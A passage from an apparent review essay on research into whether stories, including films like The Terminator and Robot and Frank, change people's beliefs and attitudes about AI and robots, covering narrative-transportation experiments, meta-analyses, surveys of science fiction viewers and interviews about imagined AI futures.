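Green and Brock tested the theory with a story adapted from a bestselling book about how people die. In the story, a student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. The students who read it then rated how much they agreed with claims the story implies but never states, such as that psychiatric patients need supervision when they go out. They also estimated how often someone dies in a stabbing at an Ohio mall, with options from once every 50 years to once a week.

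Green and Brock measured absorption by having the students rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. Some statements were about attention ("I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative"), some were about emotion or wanting to know the ending, and four were about how vividly the reader had pictured particular characters. To check the questionnaire, Green and Brock wrote a second version of the story, in which a clown blows bubbles and Katie gets the giggles. Its readers averaged 62 points, compared with 74 for readers of the murder version.

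In Green and Brock's three experiments with 440 students, the more absorbed readers gave answers closer to the story. In the first experiment, two questions asked how common stabbings are, with eight options each. The more absorbed half averaged a combined score of 11.35 and the other half 10.26. Some differences were not statistically significant in individual experiments, but all were when Green and Brock combined the three.

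In one experiment, readers also went back through the story and circled "false notes", parts that didn't ring true. The more absorbed half circled about four on average, and the less absorbed half between ten and eleven. This fits the idea that absorbed readers argue less with a story. It also fits a simpler explanation, that some readers found the story unconvincing from the start and so never got absorbed.

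Green and Brock told some students that the story came from a newspaper and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told some that it was a doctor's dream. The label made almost no difference to how absorbed the students were or what they believed, which counts against the idea that audiences simply discount fiction. About a third of the students couldn't correctly say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true, so perhaps they had ignored the label. But in a fourth experiment, readers had to confirm the label before they started, and it still made no difference. However, both stories described events that could have happened, unlike many stories about robots.

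### Why it is hard to show that absorption matters

Readers who get absorbed may differ from other readers in ways that also affect their beliefs. Someone who already thinks malls are dangerous might find a murder in a mall more gripping. Green and Brock checked for this by asking 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before they read the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. This makes it less likely that existing beliefs caused the absorption, but absorbed readers might still be more suggestible in general.

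A better test would take one story and make a random half of its readers more absorbed than the rest. Green and Brock asked some students to imagine themselves in the story, like an actor preparing for a role, and asked others to look for words a fourth-grader wouldn't understand. Neither instruction reliably changed how absorbed the students were. Several students looking for difficult words said they got caught up in the murder and stopped looking.

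The fourth experiment used a gentler story, "Two Were Left", about a boy and his dog who are starving on drifting ice. Each could kill the other for food, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. This time the word search lowered absorption, which averaged 59 points among those readers and 64 among people who read normally. On a seven-point measure of beliefs about loyalty and similar values, people who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50, the word searchers 4.65 and the normal readers 4.86.

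When absorption fell, the story's influence fell too, as the theory predicts. But the word searchers were also busy with another task and remembered slightly less of the story, so they may have been less influenced just because they took in less of it.

Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, reviewed attempts to change how absorbed readers are in a story and concluded that no method reliably does this while keeping everything else the same. Some instructions had no effect on absorption, while others changed it without changing beliefs. In their own experiment, people saw a positive or negative review before reading a story with a strong protagonist. Absorption and identification with the protagonist seemed to explain how much readers then felt in control of their own lives. This is promising, but a positive review might also make people more willing to agree with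 a story or to say that it absorbed them.

The link between absorption in a story and belief looks weak, whatever its cause. *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012) combined a decade of results and found that absorption correlated at about 0.07 with beliefs, 0.11 with attitudes and 0.22 with intentions. Squaring the first figure shows that absorption accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in people's beliefs. Stories may still change beliefs in other ways, for instance by telling people something they didn't know.

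### Whether the effect grows with time

The elaboration likelihood model, a more general theory of persuasion, implies that any beliefs people pick up from a novel should soon fade. According to this model, a change of mind lasts only if the person has thought carefully about the arguments, and few people read novels that way.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, predicted that fiction's effect on beliefs would grow over time. Readers know that a novel is partly made up, so at first they may hold back from believing what it contains. If they forget where an idea came from before they forget the idea itself, they should come to believe it more. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect.

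Appel and Richter recruited 81 people in Cologne, mostly through introductory psychology and education classes. Of these, 58 read a 19-page story about a student whose family and friends stage a fake kidnapping. The story's characters make 16 claims about the real world, half of them false, including one that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated the claims on a nine-point scale right after reading, and the other half rated them two weeks later.

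People who had read a false claim were 0.34 points closer to believing it right after reading than people who had read the unrelated story, and 0.61 points closer after two weeks. True claims had no reliable effect, presumably because most people believed them already. People who enjoy thinking hard were no better protected against the false claims than anyone else.

The experiment is much better evidence that the effect lasted two weeks than that it grew, though researchers often cite it to show that fiction becomes more persuasive with time. Each figure comes from a different group of 29 people and has a standard error of about 0.13. The increase of 0.27 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between true and false claims did widen by a statistically significant amount, from 0.34 to 0.76 points, but part of that came from readers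 becoming slightly more convinced of the true ones.

Appel and Richter also didn't test whether readers had forgotten the source. They suggest reminding people of it just before asking what they believe. If their explanation is right, the reminder should remove the effect. Even if they are right, a sleeper effect is easier to imagine for a remark about exercise than for Skynet, because hardly anyone forgets that Skynet comes from a film.

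### Everyday and fantastic settings

Many stories about AI are set in worlds quite unlike the audience's own. An early experiment by Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis suggested that an unfamiliar setting makes a story more persuasive. Students accepted even blatantly false statements by the characters, but only when the story took place at a university other than their own. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, ran three exact replications. Students again accepted the statements, but the story's setting made no difference.

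In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) tried a much larger change of setting. In two experiments, people read realistic or unrealistic stories containing correct, false or neutral information, then took a general knowledge test. They used the false information less often if it had come from an unrealistic story, so people seem to be somewhat more careful with fantasy. However, a research poster by Braasch, Blair and Kreuz describes the change of setting as only "mildly effective".

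If the same is true of films, viewers should pick up fewer false facts from a film set on a starship than from one set in an office. Some of the best-known AI films have fairly ordinary settings, though. Most of *The Terminator* takes place in Los Angeles in 1984, and most of *Ex Machina* in a house. What counts as unrealistic also changes. A computer that could hold a conversation was science fiction when *2001* came out in 1968, and now many people talk to one every day. Viewers may discount such films less than they used to.

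### The average of many experiments

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of this research. This meta-analysis combines the results of earlier experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It covers 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 people in 12 countries, who watched or listened to films, television series, radio dramas or podcasts. In 63 of these comparisons, the comparison group got no message or an unrelated one.

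The review gives its results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose people rate the chance of a machine uprising from 0 to 100, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would move the average from 30 to 36. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the people who haven't seen a story agree with its message, the same effect would mean that about 62 percent of those who have seen it agree, a net change of 12 people in every hundred. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each outcome.

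| What the story was meant to change | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95 percent range | Agreement with the story, if 50 percent agree without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 61% |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 62% |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 | 58% |
| Priorities | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 | 56% |
| Views of what others do or approve of | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 | 52% |

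Stories made only to entertain had about the same effect (0.24) as stories made to teach or persuade (0.23), so audiences can absorb a message the director didn't intend. The comparison is rough because researchers mostly tested the educational stories in the field and the entertaining ones in laboratories. Rahmani and colleagues also looked for signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished, which tends to make the effects reported by small studies larger than those reported by big ones. They found no such pattern.

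The effect seems to depend a good deal on where people watched or listened. It averaged 0.32 in laboratories and 0.28 online, but only 0.11 in the field, where experimenters tried to reach people in more natural conditions. The range for the field studies is −0.08 to 0.30, so the true effect there could be zero. People in a laboratory sit through the whole story and usually answer questions as soon as it ends, while people at home can look at their phones or change the channel.

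In almost all of the review's studies that took both short-term and long-term measurements, the effect shrank, so a sleeper effect, in which a story's influence grows over time, can't be the usual pattern. Some effects were still there more than a year later. The average effect was 0.27 in studies that measured the outcome immediately and 0.20 in those that waited between a week and two years. That difference could be chance, but the two averages come mostly from different studies with different stories, so they are weaker evidence of how long effects last.

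Only four studies measured priorities, too few to show whether stories change which subjects people care about. That is also too few to test the complaint that stories about killer robots distract people from the harms of existing AI.

### Stories compared with plain messages

An effect of 0.3 alone doesn't show that stories work better than other kinds of message. The other 14 comparisons in the review by Rahmani and colleagues set a story against a non-narrative message with equivalent content. Overall, the stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations, but the range runs from −0.13 to 0.60, so they may have had no advantage. For beliefs, the difference was 0.01.

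*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found much the same for beliefs. It combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message and measured the results immediately and again an average of two months later. The stories' advantage for beliefs was 0.02 at first and 0.11 later, neither distinguishable from zero. Stories did have a small advantage for attitudes (0.17 at first, 0.19 later) and for intentions (0.16, then 0.13). Absorption explained a very small part of the immediate advantage and none of the later one.

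A clear article about rogue AI might therefore change what a reader thinks is true about as much as a film would. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had no plot or characters, but they also raised people's ratings of what AI could do. Judging by the figures for attitudes and intentions, stories may be slightly better at changing what people want done. However, all but two of the studies that Oschatz and Marker combined were about health, and intending to get a cancer test is rather different from having a view on whether to regulate AI.

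These comparisons also leave out a film's most obvious advantage, which is that people choose to watch it. In nearly all the experiments, the researchers decided what people saw. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that entertainment's main strength may be the size and variety of its audience. Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Bostrom on existential risk, and that could matter more than any difference in how persuasive they are.

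### A conspiracy on television

Most claims in these experiments were modest ones about health, crime or unfamiliar groups of people. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) tested a story about a secret that threatens the whole world, which is closer to an AI rebellion. The story was an episode of *The X-Files* in which two FBI agents discover that a global elite is using alien technology to take over the United States.

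In the first study, 78 Belgians watched the 44-minute episode online. Half gave their views on conspiracies before watching and half afterwards. One question was whether some groups secretly possess extremely advanced military technology. Those who had seen the episode agreed with such claims slightly less (4.35 against 4.83 on a seven-point scale), though the difference could have been due to chance.

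Nera and colleagues wondered whether the episode had put people off conspiracy theories, so they repeated the study with 166 people in Britain, who read a summary and watched the last eight minutes. This time they predicted in advance that viewers would agree less, but that prediction also failed, as the episode made no difference. It didn't increase belief in conspiracies in either study, and an analysis combining the two strongly favoured the conclusion that it has no such effect. Neither study tested the effect of watching *The X-Files* every week for years, and participants in the second saw only eight minutes of the episode.

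Perhaps people accept a passing remark about exercise but notice, and argue with, the claim that a secret elite runs the world. If so, they would probably argue with the idea of a machine uprising too. Or people may already have made up their minds. Nera and colleagues describe an earlier American experiment in which an episode of *Law & Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for it. The researchers attributed the film's lack of effect to how much Americans were already arguing about gay marriage. People now argue a great deal about AI as well.

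In both *X-Files* studies, people already inclined to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more. In the second study, this was because the plot seemed more plausible and coherent to them. Similarly, if fans of AI films turn out to be more afraid of AI, their fear may have come before their interest in the films.

### What carries over to AI endings

The figure of 0.32 for beliefs doesn't measure how much a rebellion film raises the expected chance of a rebellion. Of the 63 comparisons behind the main results, 28 measured something related to health and 22 measured prejudice. None of the review's six kinds of outcome is the perceived likelihood of a future event. The question about stabbings at an Ohio mall comes closer to measuring this, but Green and Brock used it only to compare more and less absorbed readers. Without a group that hadn't read the story, they couldn't show that reading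 about a murder made anyone expect more murders.

A health drama also has a fairly clear message, such as "get vaccinated", and researchers can count how many people move towards it. The message of *The Terminator* is harder to identify. One viewer might conclude that AI will turn on us, another that brave people can defeat it, and a third only that nobody should let a computer control nuclear weapons. If viewers move in different directions, the average could stay the same even though the film changed many minds.

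People who watch a drama about an unfamiliar disease often learn something new from it. Nearly everyone already knows the story of machines revolting, so one more film about it may add little. However, most of these experiments tested a single story or series, and people see stories about AI throughout their lives. Multiplying the effect of one film by a hundred would not give the effect of a hundred films, because the later ones may add almost nothing, or may sustain a belief that would otherwise have faded.

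The evidence better supports the idea that stories affect imagination. Several statements in the absorption questionnaire are about how vividly readers pictured the events and characters, and even the clown story scored well above the minimum. Since absorption has little to do with belief, a film could leave people with a detailed picture of a robot war but hardly change how likely they think one is.

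These experiments also compare whole stories, so they can't show what an ending contributes. The clown version of the mall story came closest, since it kept much of the original and changed what happened to Katie, but Green and Brock used it to check their questionnaire, not to compare beliefs. A game like *Mass Effect 3* would suit an experiment on endings because its players go through the same war before they reach different endings. An experimenter could assign those endings at random instead of letting the players choose.

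## Whether films and novels about AI change views of AI

Researchers have studied stories about robots and AI far less than stories about health or prejudice. Sceptics can make a strong case that films and novels about AI change little. Audiences know that they are watching fiction. The people who watch the most fiction about AI chose to, so their opinions about AI may have formed before they watched it. People can also find reasons to worry about powerful machines without fiction.

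### How people use science fiction in conversation

The best evidence that audiences view fiction critically comes from British research on technologies other than AI. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) held 20 discussion groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering on a scale of millionths of a millimetre). At the time, scientists and officials were blaming films and Frankenstein headlines for the public's fears of all three.

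The participants mentioned fiction constantly and together named more than 40 books and films, but they mostly used fiction as shorthand or as a joke. One woman laughed at the phrase "Frankenstein foods" because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. The comparison with fiction made the fear of GM food sound silly to her.

Participants were also least worried about nanotechnology, the technology they most associated with fiction. Some knew it only from *Star Trek* and similar shows. Hughes and Kitzinger had found references to fiction in 26 percent of British press articles about nanotechnology, 13 percent of those about human genetics and 9 percent of those about GM crops. GM crops worried participants most, but when the researchers asked for any fiction about them, one group could think of nothing and another named *The Day of the Triffids* and "Jack and the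 Beanstalk". They objected to GM crops because they distrusted the American company Monsanto, remembered mad cow disease, and felt that nobody had asked them before changing their food.

Three technologies are too few to show that fiction has no effect. Nanotechnology may have seemed remote, whereas food affects everyone. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that people fear a technology more when it appears in more stories.

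The groups often dismissed the frightening parts of a film as fanciful but took its gadgets seriously, pointing out that the flip phones in *Star Trek* had become real. When they did think a grim story could come true, they justified this with real events, such as the thalidomide scandal or the invasion of Iraq. Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused film with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and assumed that a clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts. After the researcher explained the subject, they concluded that films had misled them.

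Few adults will say in front of strangers that they got their opinions from a film. Hughes and Kitzinger warn against taking denials of media influence at face value, because people who say they don't believe the newspapers often go on to use news reports as evidence. A few participants suspected that films affected them without their noticing. Others were readier to believe this about children or less mature viewers.

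*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, robots and AI, reports that Kitzinger later argued science fiction gives scientists an alibi. On this argument, scientists don't have to answer the public's fears if those fears come from films. That is a fair warning for the AI debate too, because a fear that starts with a film can still deserve an answer.

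### The "killer robots" survey

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents complain that the phrase exploits fears from films. In 2013 the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this claim with a representative survey of 1,000 Americans, and they explain the results in Good Authority.

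In the first test, half of the sample answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots" or "lethal robots". Carpenter reported in Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 percent strongly opposed them. One reader had suggested that a comic-book phrase might make people take the weapons less seriously, but Carpenter found no sign of that.

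The second test was whether reminding people of films about killer robots, a technique psychologists call priming, turned them against the weapons. Everyone said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on the weapons, and half afterwards. If the reminder had an effect, those who answered the film questions first should have been more hostile, but there was no significant difference across the whole sample. With 500 people in each half, a gap of up to about six percentage points could be due to chance, so the test may have missed a small effect.

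Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a great many science fiction films were more likely than others to oppose the weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. This was true only of the most dedicated fans. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as the Terminator films were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

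These last findings are partly correlational. Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the wording and order of the questions, but not how much science fiction people had watched over the years. Fans may differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology, and someone who already finds thinking machines sinister may enjoy films about them more. The stronger reaction among fans who had just answered the film questions is better evidence, because the question order was random. But it shows the effect of being reminded of the films, not of watching them, and it comes from a small part of the sample.

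An effect on fans is compatible with no visible effect on the public. Suppose that one person in ten is a dedicated fan and that the reminder turns ten in every hundred fans against the weapons. Opposition in the whole population would then rise by

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or one percentage point, which a survey of 1,000 people can't detect.

When people explained in their own words why they opposed autonomous weapons, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that most of the opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Other information can change these views. Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), another researcher's reply to Carpenter, reports that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary.

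The survey measured what people wanted done about a type of weapon, not what they expected machines to do, so it can't show whether films made anyone think a revolt was more likely.

### Two experiments with friendly robots

The clearest evidence that a film can change views of robots comes from an experiment with a gentle film about one. Appel, Krause and colleagues (*Meaning Through Fiction*, 2016) showed one of two full-length films to 56 students in Germany (average age 21). Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory befriends his household robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he has invented a time machine. Both were little-known science fiction films from 2012, and the students found them equally absorbing.

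Afterwards, the students rated statements about how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people, how well such robots fitted their principles and sense of themselves, and whether they would use one. They rated the same statements again online about two weeks later. The ratings were on scales from 1 to 5, and the table shows how much higher they were among students who had seen *Robot and Frank*.

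| | Right after the film | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Clear idea of what such a robot does | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use one | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The film gave students a much clearer picture of a helpful robot, and this effect hardly faded. The experiment doesn't show that the film made them any more willing to have one, since that effect has a standard error of about 0.25 and could easily be chance.

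Appel and colleagues nevertheless report that the film increased willingness indirectly. Their analysis follows a chain: the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt more personal connection to it, and students who felt more connected were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives the size of this indirect effect right after the film:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

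The 95 percent range runs from 0.07 to 0.70, so the chain as a whole is statistically significant. This route adds 0.30 points but the total increase is only 0.16, so the film's other effects must have partly offset it. The analysis finds a direct effect of 0.03, which leaves about −0.17 for the remaining routes. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can also put people off it.

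Only the first step in the chain is an experimental result, because students were randomly assigned to films but not to levels of connection with robots. The other two steps are correlations, which may be strong partly because the questions overlap, since a student who says that care robots fit her principles will probably also say that she would use one. The indirect effect is therefore a plausible account of how a film might influence viewers, but much weaker evidence than the first row of the table.

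The experiment was also small, with about 28 people in each group. It had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was three quarters of a standard deviation or larger, which is more than twice the average effect of stories on beliefs in the review by Rahmani and colleagues. If *Robot and Frank* had a typical effect on willingness, this experiment would probably have missed it.

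The study's strongest result concerns how clearly students could imagine robots helping elderly people. One statement used to measure this was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and students who had just watched a robot look after an old man could naturally name some. They still had that picture in mind two weeks later.

An earlier experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel in 2015 examined the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots become eerie when they look almost but not quite human. People who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read an information leaflet about it, apparently because the story made the robot seem more human. This is a better test than comparing two films, because both groups learned about the robot but only one read a story.

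Both experiments used friendly robots and measured whether people accepted them, not how people thought AI would turn out for humanity. A frightening film may not have an equal effect in the other direction. Viewers may accept a household helper as realistic and dismiss a robot army, as Hughes and Kitzinger's groups tended to do. Appel and colleagues say only that a film presenting technology as a dangerous result of human pride might produce more negative results.

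Researchers have tested frightening fiction about AI mainly with pictures. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment that paired short texts with images. Support for AI was highest among people who read about AI as a tool of progress and saw friendly helper robots, and lowest among those who read about it as an uncontrollable danger and saw characters such as Skynet and Ultron. The images seem to have mattered in combination with the text, so the experiment doesn't show how a picture of Skynet alone, or a full-length film, would affect support.

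An earlier thesis experiment by Obozintsev found less of an effect. Describing AI as both a tool of progress and a danger made people feel more positive about it, but neither description noticeably changed their opinions. Participants still mentioned killer robots from films in their comments.

### Surveys of viewers

Surveys can cover years of viewing rather than a single screening, but their results conflict on whether science fiction fans are more afraid of AI than other people.

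| When and where | People surveyed | What went with watching more science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 (Young and Carpenter) | 1,000 | More opposition to autonomous weapons, among dedicated fans |
| United States, 2015 (Liang and Lee) | 1,541 | More fear of robots and AI |
| United States, 2020 (Brewer and colleagues) | 1,936, of whom 1,205 answered twice | No overall difference in support for AI |
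| United States, 2024 | 1,015 | More support for copying minds into computers |

Pintér describes the relationship that Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee found in 2015 as moderate. It remained after they allowed for age, sex and similar differences. About 26 percent of their sample reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI.

Brewer and colleagues ran the most informative of these surveys because they questioned many of the same people in March 2020 and again about six months later. They first asked what came to mind when people thought of "artificial intelligence". About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 respondents, or fewer than 2 percent, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Nearly half mentioned robots, computers or something equally general. Some who mentioned robots may have had a film in mind, but the answers don't suggest that most Americans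 think of Skynet first.

People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a catastrophe or as a tool of progress. Those who mentioned a fictional AI supported real AI about as much as those who didn't. Films seem to have given these people examples of AI but not a common opinion about it.

Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. They then checked whether viewing habits in March predicted how people's support had changed by the autumn. Each step up in viewing, from rarely to a few times a month, a few times a week and nearly every day, was associated with a change of 0.02 points. The difference between the rarest and the most frequent viewers was therefore 0.06 points, which is almost nothing. Allowing for the margin of error,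 it is probably between −0.1 and +0.2. By comparison, people who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than those who rarely did.

That average may hide groups that moved in opposite directions. Science fiction fans who followed technology news closely scored 2.89, compared with 2.30 for people who followed it as closely but rarely watched the genre. But fans who often talked about technology with family and friends scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable, may have made menacing films look exaggerated, while people may have talked more about the menacing films because they are more fun to discuss. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't record what anyone said. Together, all the combinations they tested explained less than an additional 1% of the variation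 in people's attitudes.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked more directly whether entertainment is a major influence on how Americans see AI. Before November 2021, they held focus groups and ran an online survey with 1,222 responses. People's beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about real AI. When asked for one word to describe AI, 11 percent referred to a fictional AI such as HAL or R2-D2. About 57 percent considered the television series *Black Mirror* realistic. The relationship between the two sets of beliefs is hard to interpret, because someone who generally distrusts machines will probably judge both fictional and real ones harshly.

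Unusually, the 2024 survey asked separately what people wanted and what they expected. One of its subjects was mind uploading, the technology that saves and then transforms the hero of *Transcendence*. Support for developing it, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose by about 0.3 points with each step up in science fiction viewing. But frequent viewers were not significantly more likely to think anyone would succeed in developing it. Viewers who felt more absorbed in science fiction did rate success as slightly more likely.

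None of these surveys can establish that viewing causes an attitude. A general interest in technology, for example, may lead people both to watch science fiction and to favour new inventions. Surveying the same people twice helps, because it accounts for their initial views, but something else may still have changed the minds of those who watch more. Science fiction is also a broad category. Devoted viewers of *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* would give the same answer when asked how often they watch it, and any opposite effects would cancel out.

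### What chatbots may have changed

Most of this research predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it describes people who had never used a modern chatbot. In 2020, when Brewer and colleagues asked Americans what AI brought to mind, only 9 percent named a specific example or use, such as Siri or self-driving cars. Many more people could now answer from experience, which may leave films with less influence. That experience could also give films more influence, if talking with a chatbot makes HAL seem less far-fetched.

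An experiment suggests that using a chatbot corrects some beliefs about AI more than others. In April 2023, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants hold a short conversation with a chatbot (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). Those who did were less afraid of the chatbot and had a more realistic view of its abilities. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine. But they were no less afraid of more abstract or speculative uses, and no more hopeful about what AI might do for society.

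So fiction could still influence ideas about the distant future, where people have no experience to go on, but this doesn't show that it does. Schmidt and colleagues tested one brief chat with a system that is now very old, and years of daily use might change people's wider expectations as well.

Pintér reviewed research in English up to 2025 and found few experiments that directly measure how science fiction affects attitudes to AI, and a lack of studies that follow people over a long period. In one study that asked about the future, Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Nearly half of the students then considered a technological takeover realistic. But, as Pintér points out, the study doesn't show what they had thought beforehand. Without that information or a comparison group that saw no films, we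 can't tell whether the films raised the students' expectations of a takeover, lowered them or had no effect.

### An experiment on endings

A better experiment would compare endings directly, as one using *Mass Effect 3* could. For a fuller test, researchers could film one story about a powerful AI with four different last acts: rebellion, benevolent culling, merger and peaceful coexistence. They would randomly assign each participant to watch one of these versions or an equally absorbing film without AI.

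Several weeks later, all participants would answer a survey that seemed unrelated to the film. This would reduce the polite answers that Lowe and colleagues suspected among their climate filmgoers. Participants would first describe, in their own words, how life with AI might look in 50 years, because the later questions would put ideas in their heads. Then they would say which outcomes they thought possible and give each a probability from 0 to 100 percent. Finally, they would say what they wanted governments to do.

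Everyone would have to give a probability for every ending, including those they hadn't seen. If each group gave a higher probability only to the ending it had seen, such as rebellion or merger, the endings themselves would be changing expectations. If all four AI groups gave higher probabilities to every dramatic outcome than the fifth group did, the likelier explanation would be that any film about powerful AI makes an extraordinary future easier to believe in. If the groups described different futures but gave the same probabilities, the film would have changed only what people imagined.

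Researchers could also run the test Appel and Richter suggested by reminding a random half of each group about the film just before the questions. If the film's influence depends on people forgetting the source, the reminder should bring the groups' estimates closer together. If the reminder pushed the estimates further apart, as a reminder seems to have done with the opinions of the fans in Young and Carpenter's study, the film would be working more like an example that people call to mind.

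The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 175 people in each group. For a difference of 0.1, which is close to what Rahmani and colleagues found outside laboratories, they need about 1,570 in each. Five groups of that size would total nearly 8,000 people, and some would drop out before the second survey. This would be expensive but realistic, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their experiments on headlines.

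The result would still apply to only one film. To learn how years of such stories affect people, researchers would have to assign people different films over many months, or follow a large group of teenagers and compare their expectations before and after they discover the genre.

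## Whether familiar endings make other futures harder to imagine

A film about AI might not change how likely its viewers think a machine uprising is, but it could still affect which other futures they can describe. Vicsek and Pinter think stories about AI have this effect. Most of the students they interviewed could tell a detailed story about AI going badly but had little to say about it going well, a difference the researchers call the imagination gap.

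### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The students described a bad future and a good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen.

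The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. One first described everything in flames and people running away from robots, then a robot dictatorship with humans living in smaller civilisations, before admitting that this was probably from some film. About a third of the students sometimes gave a title instead of a description, such as "Like the Matrix!", and assumed the interviewer would fill in the rest. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted at some point.

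Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, though some were detailed. One student wanted better health care, better education and more security in every country, goals that almost any political party would support. Others described robots that clean, cook and wash the dishes. Only a few named any hopeful science fiction, and their examples were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which is an obvious utopia. In *Elysium*, the rich live on a space station and leave everyone else on a ruined Earth. Some students borrowed from the pleasant opening scenes of films, before things go wrong.

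The bad futures also involved bigger changes, with machines taking over or making people useless, while the good ones left society much as it is, with less housework for people to do.

More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Fewer said the good one was, including one who explained that they wanted it to happen. Vicsek and Pinter suspect some wishful thinking in such answers.

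The students mostly didn't expect the future they could describe in most detail. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most of the rest were in between. One found "a little bit of truth" in the films but thought it "terribly amplified". If anything like a film's disaster did happen, they typically thought it would be 100 to 200 years away. A mildly good future, in which robots make daily life easier, seemed more achievable to them. A few had become more hopeful about AI because they found the films too negative.

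In the second round, students relied less on films and more on their own use of ChatGPT and image generators. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but hardly anyone assumed this by the second round. After using AI, some thought a chatbot this fluent made the films' old plots more believable, while others thought it showed how exaggerated they were.

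### Whether films caused the gap

A sample of sixty students in one city is enough to find a pattern but too small and local to estimate how common it is. Vicsek and Pinter also judged how detailed the descriptions were by reading them. They report no counts of features such as events or characters, so another reader might find a smaller difference in detail.

The larger problem is that Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of students who hadn't grown up with stories about robots. They also don't report whether the gap was wider among the 15 who liked science fiction than among the 45 who didn't.

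Mentioning a film doesn't prove that the film supplied the idea, because a title can just be a convenient label. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, yet seven of them mentioned it unprompted. Films could have influenced them without their noticing, or films could simply be likely to come up in a half-hour conversation about robots.

The second round is a weak test of whether films are the main cause of the gap, since it involved different students and much else had changed since the first. If films were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk when students began to rely on them less. Chatbots gave students more material for good futures, but the futures they imagined were mostly a slightly more convenient present, and many still found imagining the future hard. Either the influence of films outlasts people's reliance on them, or something else contributes to the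 gap.

Films could also cause the gap in two different ways. Vicsek and Pinter mainly argue that fiction provides templates for bad futures and hardly any for good ones. If they are right, people in a world without *The Terminator* would imagine bad futures less clearly, but they would be no better at imagining good ones. The other possibility is interference, in which a familiar ending comes to mind first and keeps people from thinking of anything else. In that case, forgetting *The Terminator* would help people imagine other futures. The interviews fit both explanations, but psychologists have tested some of the processes that interference would require.

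### Judging by what comes to mind

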